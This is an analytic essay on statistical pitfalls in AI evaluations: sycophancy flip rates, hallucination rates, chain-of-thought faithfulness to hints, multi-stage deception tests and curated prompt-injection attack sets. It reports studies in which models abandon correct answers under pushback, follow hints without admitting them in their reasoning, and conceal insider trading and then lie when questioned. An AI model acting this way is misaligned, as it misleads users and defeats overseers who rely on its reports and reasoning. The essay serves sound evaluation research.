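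The correct answers were not nested either. If they had been, the other four models would have answered all 214 of the questions that Mistral got right, and the common subset would have included them all. The subset kept 63 of the 65 stereotype questions that Mistral got right, but only 29 of the 79 pathology questions.

Adding or removing a model can change the common subset, and with it every other model's rate. A similar problem arises in long medical trials, where the group of always-survivors can change from one follow-up to the next, as *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) notes. A published rate on a common subset is therefore hard to compare with the rate of a model added later, unless the tester recalculates all the rates or keeps the old subset and reports how many of its questions the new model fails.

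Even a few questions can matter when the subset is small. Gupta and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after moving the answer-format instruction from the pushback to the original question. On the 42 questions the model had first answered correctly, the rate at which it gave way rose by 14.3 percentage points. On the 36 of these that another model had also answered correctly, it rose by 19.0 points. The rate on the six excluded questions must therefore have fallen by about 14 points on average. Gupta and colleagues sensibly put little weight on either figure alone.

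A larger pool of questions helps. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models on 1,000 exam questions that all of them first answered correctly. At the overlap rate Islam and colleagues found, a tester would need to start with about 3,600 questions to end up with 1,000.

### Weighting by difficulty

A tester who knows how difficult the questions are does not have to discard 400 of the strong model's correct answers. The tester can instead calculate a flip rate for each level of difficulty and average the rates with the same weights for every model. With equal weights for easy and hard questions, both models in the example score 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. This estimates how often each model would flip if half of the questions it answered correctly were easy and half were hard.

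Choosing the weights means choosing what to estimate. Weights of 90% and 10% would reproduce the 14% from the common subset. Equal weights give hard questions more influence, and the weak model's result on those is based on only 50 answers. The 95% interval around its 30% would therefore extend about 7 points either way, compared with 3 points around its 14% on the common subset.

Weighting is also only as good as the measure of difficulty. If the weak model's 50 correct answers were to the easiest of the hard questions, its rate for "hard" questions would still come from an easier test than the strong model's. Medical researchers have the same problem when they use weighting to estimate effects among always-survivors, because they must predict who belongs to that group from recorded characteristics such as age.

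Huang and Zhang measured difficulty separately for each model. They collected 21 first verdicts from each model on each story and calculated how close the story was to the model's own decision boundary, where it is equally likely to give either verdict. If p is the share of verdicts on one side, their measure of closeness is

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

This measure is 0 when all 21 verdicts agree and approaches 1 when they divide evenly. Stories count as near the boundary if at least 4 of the 21 verdicts are in the minority. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the pushback had an effect 39.7 points larger on these stories than on stories where all 21 verdicts agreed. When the user disputed the verdict mildly, the difference was 36.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, the stated opinion had an effect of 92 points on the ten stories near its boundary, 17.5 points on those where its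 verdicts all agreed, and 25.5 points on average over all stories.

These moral stories have no agreed right answers, so the study does not test the baseline-correct filter. It does support the idea behind the easy and hard questions, that a model's overall rate depends heavily on how many uncertain items are on the list. But for the three models that the stated opinion moved most, about half of the total effect came from stories on which all 21 of the model's first verdicts agreed. There were between 175 and 223 such stories out of 240, depending on the model.

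A tester could weight questions by a general measure of difficulty, such as how many students answer them correctly, to compare models on similar questions. Weighting by each model's own uncertainty instead compares models when they are equally unsure, possibly on quite different questions. A company choosing an AI tutor for schoolchildren would probably want the general measure, while a researcher studying whether a training method makes models more deferential might prefer to use each model's uncertainty.

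The remedies so far give these results for the two models in the example:

| Method | What it measures | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own correct answers | Flips among the questions that this model first got right | 14% | 28% |
| Fixed denominator, flips | Correct answers lost, as a share of the whole list | 7% | 25% |
| Fixed denominator, correct answers | Answers still correct after pushback (higher is better) | 43% | 65% |
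| Common subset, if nested | Flips among the questions that both models first got right | 14% | 14% |
| Equal weights for easy and hard | Flips on a standard mix of questions that a model gets right | 30% | 30% |

The common subset is a good default for comparing how easily models abandon correct answers, if it is large and covers the topics of interest. Weighting is more attractive when the subset is small and the tester has a difficulty measure that doesn't come from the models under test. The fixed-denominator rates suit questions about the combined result of ability and sycophancy, and they are easier to interpret together than separately.

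### Lucky first answers

A model can pass the filter by guessing. In the pathology questions that Islam and colleagues used, the answer was always yes or no, and Mistral got 79 of 150 right, or 53%. Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers and tosses a coin for the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/2, and 53% implies that Mistral knew about eight answers and guessed 71 correctly. The same calculation for Gemini, which got 99 right, gives 48 known answers and 51 lucky guesses. (The coin toss is a crude assumption, since a model might misread the slides in a consistent way.)

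Lucky answers lead to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If Mistral answered the pathology questions again without any pressure and with new random guesses, it would get about 36 of its 79 correct answers wrong, an apparent flip rate of 45%. On a yes-or-no question, every such error would match the user's wrong claim. The risk is greatest in a single-turn test, where the model can't see its earlier answer. Islam and colleagues mainly measured signs of giving way in the model's reasoning, which should exclude many of these accidental flips.

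Testers can reduce the problem in several ways. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), an early study of ten models now long out of date, left out any task on which a model scored less than 5 points above guessing. Under that rule, Mistral would not have qualified for the pathology questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies a stricter filter to multiple-choice questions. A model passes only if it still answers correctly when the options are reordered.

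A more general method is to ask each question several times before applying any pressure. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 60% chance on each of another 500. A filter based on one answer keeps about 775 questions, and the model would get 19% of them wrong if asked again without pressure. A filter that requires five correct answers out of five keeps about 426, and the error rate on asking again falls to 8%. The stricter filter gives a cleaner measurement, but the test becomes narrower and easier because it loses nearly half of the 775 questions, and most of those lost are the uncertain ones on which pushback has its largest effects.

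Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, only hides the uncertainty. A model that favours the right answer by 51% to 49% would look as certain as one that favours it by 99% to 1%. A zero temperature can also hide sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues note that a model that gives way to pushback on 20% of attempts would appear never to give way, because holding its answer is still the most likely response. They instead sampled 20 answers per question under each kind of pushback.

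A matched control helps separate the effect of pushback from ordinary variation. If a model changes 30% of its answers after pushback and 12% after a neutral request to answer again, the pushback accounts for 18 points. The control should use fresh answers, because the answers used to select the questions were all correct by construction. Huang and Zhang found that models stick to an earlier answer much more than independent guesses would suggest, but answers in the control can still vary a lot. On the longer problems in a separate arithmetic test, Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pushback.

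Subtracting the control does not entirely solve the problem of lucky answers. In another experiment, Huang and Zhang replaced a model's usual verdict with one it had given in only a minority of its 21 attempts, then applied pushback. In nine of the ten models, the pushback moved between 32.5% and 76.8% more of these verdicts to the usual side than the control did, and its wording made little difference. They interpret this mainly as the model returning to its normal answer, not deferring to the user. A tester can recognise such cases by collecting repeated first answers, but not from a single answer and a control.

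### Corrections and wrong first answers

The baseline-correct filter discards every question that a model first answered wrongly, although sycophancy may affect those answers too. A fuller record counts four outcomes, according to whether the answer was right before and after the pushback. Suppose that in the easy-and-hard example the user merely asks "Are you sure?", and that each model then corrects 20% of its wrong answers:

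| Before and after pushback | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 430 | 650 |
| Right, then wrong | 70 | 250 |
| Wrong, then right | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 400 | 80 |

The weak model's accuracy rises from 50% to 53%, while the strong model's falls from 90% to 67%. Reporting only the change in accuracy would make the strong model look far worse, even though both models respond to pushback in the same way on equally difficult questions.

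In the study by Laban and colleagues, for example, Cohere's Command-XL lost only 1.3 points of accuracy after being challenged, compared with 5.5 for Google's PaLM-Bison and 6.4 for GPT-4. But it changed 11.8% of its correct answers, slightly more than PaLM-Bison's 9.7% and GPT-4's 10.4%. The researchers say Command-XL lost so little accuracy partly because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

A pooled flip rate also depends on how many questions the model initially got right. Gupta and colleagues found that when the user named an answer, Qwen2.5-3B switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one in 43.5% of samples, and from a wrong answer to the user's right one in 77.8%. If the model was initially right on half of the questions, the pooled rate would be 61%. If it was initially right on 90% of them, the pooled rate would be 47%, even with both separate rates unchanged. Gupta and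 colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately.

Models can also rank differently on the questions that the filter discards. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models a wrong suggestion that always differed from the model's original answer. In 23 of 24 comparisons, a model adopted the suggestion more often when its original answer had been wrong. When the models reasoned step by step and the suggestion came from the user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted it on 17% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, against 24% for GPT-3.5. On the questions they had originally answered wrongly, the rates were 45% for Claude and 27% for GPT-3.5. A test that kept only the initially correct answers would show only that Claude was less sycophantic.

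A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one when the user expressed a contrary opinion, often after visibly redoing the calculation. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, and usually showed no calculation. A single flip rate would count Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's mistakes together.

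Four outcomes are too few for some tests. The wrong suggestions that Feng and colleagues used could move a model from one wrong answer to another, and the table would count this as "wrong, then wrong", the same as an answer that never changed. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets models answer "uncertain" as well as yes or no, and counts changes from correct to uncertain separately. In these cases the model has abandoned a correct answer without agreeing with the user. Without the separate count, a developer could seem to have eliminated a model's sycophancy by making it answer "uncertain" whenever a user disagrees.

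## Rates whose denominator depends on the model's own behaviour

A tester can measure sycophancy with or without a baseline-correct filter, but some safety metrics are defined with a filter. A "hallucination rate" may cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and a test of whether a model sticks to a lie can only cover the runs in which it lied. The behaviour being tested then partly determines which cases count, so a change in the model can change the rate just by changing the denominator.

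### Hallucination rates

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 short-answer questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then

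hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Correct answers do not appear in the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, keeps this definition.

The name "hallucination rate" is easy to misread, because the rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, instead describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142% of the questions. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so its wrong answers made up about 40% of the total. The news site The Decoder explains more accurately that a high rate indicates overconfidence, not ignorance.

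Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions and never give a partially correct answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong | 100 | 200 |
| Declined | 100 | 400 |
| Hallucination rate | 100/200 = 50% | 200/600 = 33% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 11% | 33% |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than Model A but gives twice as many wrong answers. A's rate is calculated over the 200 questions it can't answer correctly, while B's is calculated over 600 questions, many of which A answers correctly.

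Several changes to Model B would move its hallucination rate in a misleading direction. The net score in the last column is Artificial Analysis's summary figure, 100 × (right − wrong)/total.

| Change to Model B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 | 400 | 33% | 20 |
| Learns 200 answers it used to decline | 600 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 40 |
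| Learns 100 answers it used to get wrong | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% | 40 |
| Declines 100 questions it used to get wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 | 17% | 30 |
| Declines 100 questions it used to get right | 300 | 200 | 500 | 29% | 10 |

The rate rises by 17 points if the model learns 200 new facts and falls by nearly 5 points if it refuses to answer 100 questions it knows the answers to, although the number of errors stays the same in both cases. In the extreme case, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also mentions, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, so its hallucination rate would be 0%.

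Two real models from 2025 show the same reversal as A and B. GPT-5 had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro Preview (81% versus 88%). But GPT-5 answered only 39% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, compared with Gemini's 40%.

The rates for autumn 2026 come from two Artificial Analysis announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

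| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% | Not given | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50% | About 65% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% | About 2% |

(The accuracy for Opus 5.5 follows from its net score of 48. If x is its accuracy, then x − 0.5(1 − x) = 0.48, so x is about 0.65.)

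The three models with known accuracy rank the same by either measure, so the claim that the Gemini models make far fewer errors than Opus 5.5 is sound. The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 is less certain. If Astra's accuracy was 71%, it would have answered 17% of all questions wrongly, the same share as Opus 5.5, even though its hallucination rate was nine points higher. If its accuracy was 68%, the same as Claude Fable 5.1's, the share would be 19%. Either accuracy figure is plausible, since Artificial Analysis reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra.

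The net score doesn't solve the problem, because different models can have nearly the same score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used an earlier set of questions, Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra scored 43. Argon was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on about 8%, while Astra was right on 63% and wrong on about 19%. Users who most need to avoid wrong answers, such as hospitals, might reasonably choose Argon even though Astra gets more questions right.

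Rates from different versions of the test are not comparable either. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the questions in October, it removed some that had become too easy and revised others that were ambiguous or erroneous. Argon's accuracy barely changed, from 50% to 48%, but its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed. Faulty questions can affect a hallucination rate more than accuracy, because a true answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, and the rate's denominator includes only the questions a model misses. If a model gave the true answer to twenty such questions in a test of 1,000, they would add 2 points to its overall error share. They would account for 10 points of its hallucination rate if it missed 200 questions in total, and about 3 points if it missed 600.

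### Whether written reasoning admits to a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Someone who monitors this text for signs of trouble needs it to mention whatever influenced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. In one common test, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, a judge checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

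Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, a note about what the automated grader expects, and an answer from an illicitly accessed answer key. The definition is

faithfulness rate = (influenced runs that acknowledge the hint)/(influenced runs)

A run counts as influenced only if the model's answer changed and now matches the hint. A run drops out if the model ignored the hint, switched to another option, or had already chosen the hinted option. A model that resists hints well therefore has few runs left to score.

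The number of influenced runs varied widely. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gives the counts for five kinds of text hint, which amount to 2,490 hinted runs per model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the results for five of the models imply these numbers of silent uses, meaning runs in which the model followed the hint without acknowledging it:

| Model | Influenced runs | Faithfulness rate | Silent uses | Silent uses, share of 2,490 runs |
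|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 91 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 301 | 12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 149 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 415 | 16.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 369 | 14.8% |

The faithfulness rates of DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 differ by 1.7 points, which is well within sampling noise. But DeepSeek-R1 used hints silently twice as often, because it followed more than twice as many of them. Under both of the other judges Young tried, DeepSeek-R1 had a higher faithfulness rate and also more silent uses, about 62 to 49 with one judge and 100 to 80 with the other.

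Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest faithfulness rate of all 12 models, yet it had fewer silent uses than Qwen3.5-27B. The order of the silent-use counts reversed under a judging method that combined a list of phrases with a panel of language models, which gave Qwen only about 14 silent uses and Seed about 385.

Pooling all runs in which a hint changed the answer also gives more weight to the kinds of hint that a model follows most often. Across all the models, the illicit answer key changed 3,232 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 79.4% of those runs. A claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation changed only 650 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 35.5%. The pooled acknowledgement rate was 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. When Young gave the five kinds of hint equal weight, the order reversed, with GPT-OSS-120B at 65.1% and Qwen3.5-27B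 at 69.5%.

Training can make a model safer while lowering its faithfulness rate, the share of followed hints that it acknowledges. Suppose that in 1,000 hinted runs a model follows 200 blatant hints and acknowledges 180, and follows 100 subtle hints and acknowledges 30. Its faithfulness rate is 210/300, or 70%. Its developer then trains it to ignore blatant hints. The model now follows only the 100 subtle hints and still acknowledges 30, so its rate falls to 30%, even though the number of hints it follows without acknowledging them has fallen from 90 to 70.

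How a tester picks the hinted option also affects which runs can count. Young chose one wrong option at random for each question and used it for every model, so a model that had already picked that option could not be influenced. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava instead chose among the options the model had not picked. This keeps every question eligible, but two models may then get different hints on the same question. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, in which case the numerator would be too small as well.

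### Follow-up questions after a deception

Some tests of deception have several stages, and a model reaches each later stage only by misbehaving in the one before. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a well-known test by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated company. It received an insider tip, could trade on it, and then had to report to its own manager. The prompt contained no instruction to lie.

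*When Agents Collude* (2026) uses the same scenario with a follow-up. The manager mentions that the merger is now public and asks whether the model knew about it beforehand. The researchers put this question only to models that had traded on the tip and then concealed the reason. A judge counts the reply as deceptive if it would lead the manager to believe that the model had no prior knowledge, even if it misleads only by omission. The resulting rate is

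doubling-down rate = (runs with a deceptive reply)/(runs that traded on the tip, concealed it and got the question)

Runs in which the model refused to trade or reported honestly are therefore missing. Suppose two models behave as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trades on the tip | 800 | 100 |
| Trades and conceals the reason | 600 | 20 |
| Trades, conceals and gives a deceptive reply | 300 | 16 |
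| Doubling-down rate | 50% | 80% |
| Deceptive replies, share of all runs | 30% | 1.6% |

A manager would receive 19 times as many deceptive replies from Model A as from Model B, even though B seems more persistent in its deception. B's 80% also comes from only 20 runs, so its 95% interval extends from about 58% to 92%. Most of the test's 1,000 runs are not in this rate's denominator, so they don't make it more precise.

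B's 20 runs may also be unusual. If training removed the lies that the model would have admitted to, only those it would stick to would be left. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* notes that changing the system prompt substantially changed how often the model made the insider trade, so one model's doubling-down rates under two prompts could also describe different kinds of runs.

Other studies of deception use similar denominators. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) told models to deceive, asked a follow-up question, and measured how many of the deceptive replies matched the original lie. The share was as high as 87.6%, but between 47% and 59% for two models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 largely stopped deceiving after their first answer, which left fewer replies from which to calculate their consistency.

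*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in conversations with simulated customers. The rate at which models lied without being told to stayed around 24–25% whatever the customer's initial trust, but greater trust made each lie more likely to succeed and less likely to be detected. Success and detection are both measured as shares of lies, so the researchers based that comparison on the 11 models that lied in at least 20% of cases at low trust. They also warn that some of the remaining results rest on few lies. Restricting the comparison is sensible, but it means the finding applies to models that lie fairly often, and more honest models might differ.

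A conditional rate can also be undefined. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke commitments in six games and how often they had planned to do so. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in 1,000 trials of one game, so the share of its broken commitments that were planned would be 0/0. Reporting that share as 0% would wrongly suggest that the model broke commitments without planning to.

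### Why researchers use conditional rates

The main argument for a conditional rate is that it separates a model's tendency to behave in a certain way from its opportunities to do so. Jackson and colleagues say the hallucination rate helps users understand how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. The overall error share doesn't measure this, because a model with little knowledge and good judgement may make as many errors as one with wide knowledge and poor judgement. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for instance, answered only 16% of the original questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit systems with search tools, where it can look up an answer when it recognises that it doesn't know it.

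The argument is at least as strong for faithfulness. Someone who reads a model's reasoning to find hidden influences needs to know how often an influence shows up there when one exists. A model that follows one hint in 1,000 and never mentions it uses hints silently in only 0.1% of cases, but its reasoning would be useless for detecting a more persuasive influence. Likewise, an investigator who already knows that a model has concealed a trade wants to know whether it will confess.

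Medicine uses both kinds of rate for a similar reason. A disease's case fatality rate is the share of people with the disease who die of it, and its mortality rate is the share of the whole population who do. A doctor with a sick patient cares about the case fatality rate. But a vaccine that prevents mostly mild cases can raise that rate and still save lives, so a health ministry choosing a vaccine cares more about the mortality rate.

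Even so, these conditional rates don't isolate the tendency perfectly. The hallucination rate omits guesses that turn out to be right. Suppose two models each lack the answer to 500 questions and guess on 250 of them. If 10% of one model's guesses are right, it has 225 wrong answers among the 475 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 47%. If 40% of the other model's guesses are right, it has 150 among 400, or 38%. The rates differ even though both models guess equally often when they don't know the answer. Lucky guesses should be less common on AA-Omniscience than on a multiple-choice test, because the answers are specific names, dates and numbers, but an educated guess can still succeed.

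The cases in the denominator may also differ in difficulty from model to model, as they do after filtering for initially correct answers. Suppose Model B in the 1,000-question example misses all 200 questions that Model A misses, and gives wrong answers to 120 of them. On those 200 questions, B's hallucination rate is 60% and A's is 50%. B's overall rate is lower, at 33%, because it gives wrong answers to only 80 of the other 400 questions it misses.

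### Publishing the joint counts

A tester doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of rate, because a simple identity connects them:

share of all cases = (share of cases that qualify) × (conditional rate)

For DeepSeek-R1, hints influenced 47.9% of the hinted runs, and 25.2% of those influenced runs were silent, which gives 12.1% of all hinted runs. For MiniMax-M2.5, the corresponding figures are 22.2%, 26.9% and 6.0%. When influenced, the two models are silent about equally often, so DeepSeek-R1 has more silent runs because it is easier to influence. A developer would need different remedies for being easily influenced and for being silent about it.

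*LH-Deception* (2025) comes close to this practice. For each model, it reports how often the model deceived, the average severity of deception over all interactions, and the average severity over deceptive interactions only. It also found that models that needed more interactions to finish a task tended to deceive more. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually finished in one attempt, while DeepSeek models often needed several. A model's ability therefore affects how many chances it has to deceive, so it is useful to report deception per task as well as per interaction.

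The safest rule is to publish the joint counts, which are the numbers of cases with each combination of qualifying behaviour and outcome:

| Test | Counts to publish for each model |
|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined |
| Hints, separately for each kind | All hinted runs; influenced runs that acknowledge the hint; influenced runs that don't |
| Insider trading | All runs; runs with a trade; runs that also conceal it; runs that get the follow-up question; deceptive replies |

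A reader can use these counts to calculate both rates, put an interval on each, and see when a striking percentage comes from a handful of cases. Someone who knows only that GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59% cannot tell how many wrong answers it gave, and combining rounded percentages can multiply the rounding errors. If the tester also releases the result for each question, readers can compare two models on the questions that both missed, or on the hints that both followed.

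## Checking which model the attacks were built against

Attackers usually develop a jailbreak or prompt injection by trying it on a particular model. In a direct attack, that model is also the one being tested. In a transferred attack, the attacker develops the text on one model (the source) and then uses it on another (the target). *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) counts an attack as transferred only if the attacker doesn't adjust it to the target at all.

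Testers often collect attacks that have already worked and run the whole collection on every model. A curated attack set like this is easy to reuse and gives every model the same inputs. But each attack is in the set because it broke some model, and that model may be one of those being compared.

### How a curated set penalises its source

Suppose Models A and B are equally easy to attack. A tester writes 1,000 attacks and tries each one once on Model A. On A, 100 of the attacks are strong and work half the time, while the other 900 are weak and work 5% of the time. On B, 100 are also strong and 900 are weak, but only 50 attacks are strong on both models. The average success rate over all 1,000 attacks is 9.5% on either model.

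The tester keeps the attacks that worked on A. On average there are 95, of which 50 are strong on A and 45 are weak ones that got lucky. About 27.5 of the 95 are strong on B. If the tester runs the set on both models, the expected rates are

- Model A: (50 × 0.5 + 45 × 0.05)/95 = 29%
- Model B: (27.5 × 0.5 + 67.5 × 0.05)/95 = 18%

A now looks much weaker than B. If the tester counts the original successes instead of rerunning the attacks on A, the comparison is even worse, at 100% against 18%.

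A's fall from 100% to 29% is regression to the mean. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version in public model rankings, where the top score tends to be partly luck. Its corrections to the top score ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. The effect is much larger for attacks because a single success or failure is far noisier than an average over many questions.

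Running the attacks again removes the effect of luck, but the gap between 29% and 18% remains because the tester searched for weak points only in A.

### What the competition measured

Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition chose which of 13 models to attack and could switch at any time. Each participant saw the models under random false names, in alphabetical order, with the first selected by default, so the starting model was effectively random. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. They take this as a sign that the differences in success rate come from the models.

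That seems broadly right, but the number of people is a weak measure of effort. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts, compared with 12,000 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave, after participants had had time to learn what worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition by the same organiser, the security company Gray Swan, warns that the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model joined late.

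Participants could try an attack in a private chat, see the model's reply, and then either submit the attack for judging or revise it and try again. They submitted about a quarter of their chats.

A rate per submission would depend heavily on how selective the participants were. If 30 of 1,000 attempts work and participants submit only the 100 most promising, including all 30 successes, the rate per submission is 30%. If they submit 500, it is 6%. Participants may also be more selective with some models than others, for example because failed attacks are easier to spot in some models' replies. The published rates avoid this problem by dividing successes by chats, but they will be too low if participants didn't submit some attacks that worked.

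### What the transfer tests found

The researchers then built a curated set of 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each pair of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models and on two newer models, leaving out computer-use attacks for models that could not process images. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. These are far higher than the competition rates because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. The ranking also changed somewhat, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but its 45% rate on the curated set was lower than the rates for Qwen and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

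Attacks that had worked on robust models transferred much better than the rest:

| Source of the attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150) | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (454) | 1–5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276) | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

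Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They also point out that participants could adapt a strategy from one model to another during the competition, which may have made attacks seem more transferable than they are.

The top left cell shows regression to the mean. All 44 attacks had worked on Opus 4.5 once, but the researchers report only that at least half worked again. They report the same for the other Claude and GPT models.

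These figures also give a rough idea of how much a model's score depends on the attacks built against it. Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% on 2,679 attacks is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of those came from the 44 attacks that people had built against it. Without those 44, its rate would be no more than about 1.7%. The set also includes 344 attacks built against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leaving them out would lower that model's rate from 45% to 44% if half of them worked again, and to 37% if all of them did. Including these attacks therefore raises both models' rates, but by far too little to explain the difference between them.

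It also can't explain why Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro scored only 16%. But Gemini 3 Pro also had the advantage that nobody had adapted any of the attacks to it. Old attack sets tend to favour new models for this reason. The result for Moonshot's Kimi K2 is more convincing because the bias works against it. The version that reasons before answering scored 30% and the version that doesn't scored 35%, even though only the reasoning version had supplied attacks.

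### Attackers and models trained against each other

An automated attacker can also be more effective against some models than others. Reflection AI commissioned Gray Swan to test Beam, its first open-weight model, and describes the tests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan collected 85 records of AI agents at work. For each one, it replayed the agent's earlier steps to the tested model, inserted an injection written by an automated attacker called Shade, and let the model continue. The report advises caution when comparing models, because Shade was trained against Claude models and because replaying a record on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour.

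Because of the first caveat, Claude models probably look somewhat weaker relative to Beam and other models than they would if the attacker had been trained equally on all of them. The size of this bias is hard to guess because attacks on the most robust Claude models transferred well to other models in the competition.

Replaying a record could bias the results in either direction. A model might ignore an injection because the tools and earlier steps are unfamiliar, or follow one because the record makes it appear to have already behaved carelessly. Replay lets the tester put every model in exactly the same situation, but that situation may not reveal much. In a separate test by Reflection AI, models continued fixed records that had reached a harmful decision, and eight of the 13 never complied. When an automated user pressured those eight models over up to 15 turns, they complied at rates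 between 4.4% and 37.0%.

A developer's training can instead make a model look too strong. If Model B's developer obtains the 95 attacks in the first example and trains B to resist only those, B's rate on the set might fall from 18% to nearly zero. Its rate on new attacks of the same kind would still be about 9.5%.

Developers usually have good reasons to train on successful attacks. Reflection AI commissioned 1,500 hours of testing by human attackers from two companies and used failures from earlier rounds to train Beam. This should make Beam safer, but if the same people test it again with similar methods, their results will probably overstate how well it resists other attackers. Dziemian and colleagues give each partner laboratory the attack data on its own models. If a laboratory trains on that data, its next models will have an advantage on the old attack set over models from developers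 that never received the data.

A near-zero success rate against a well-known attack could reflect either general robustness or familiarity with that attack. Reflection AI cautions that its own results with one fixed injection do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Rewording the attack is an easy first check. If a model resists the published version but fails on a paraphrase, it is probably less robust than its original score suggested.

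### Capability and robustness

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used curated attacks from Gray Swan's earlier competition to test whether more capable models are harder to attack. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate of the attacks. The R² was 0.097, so a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The report concludes that more capable models do not reliably have stronger safeguards, and that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

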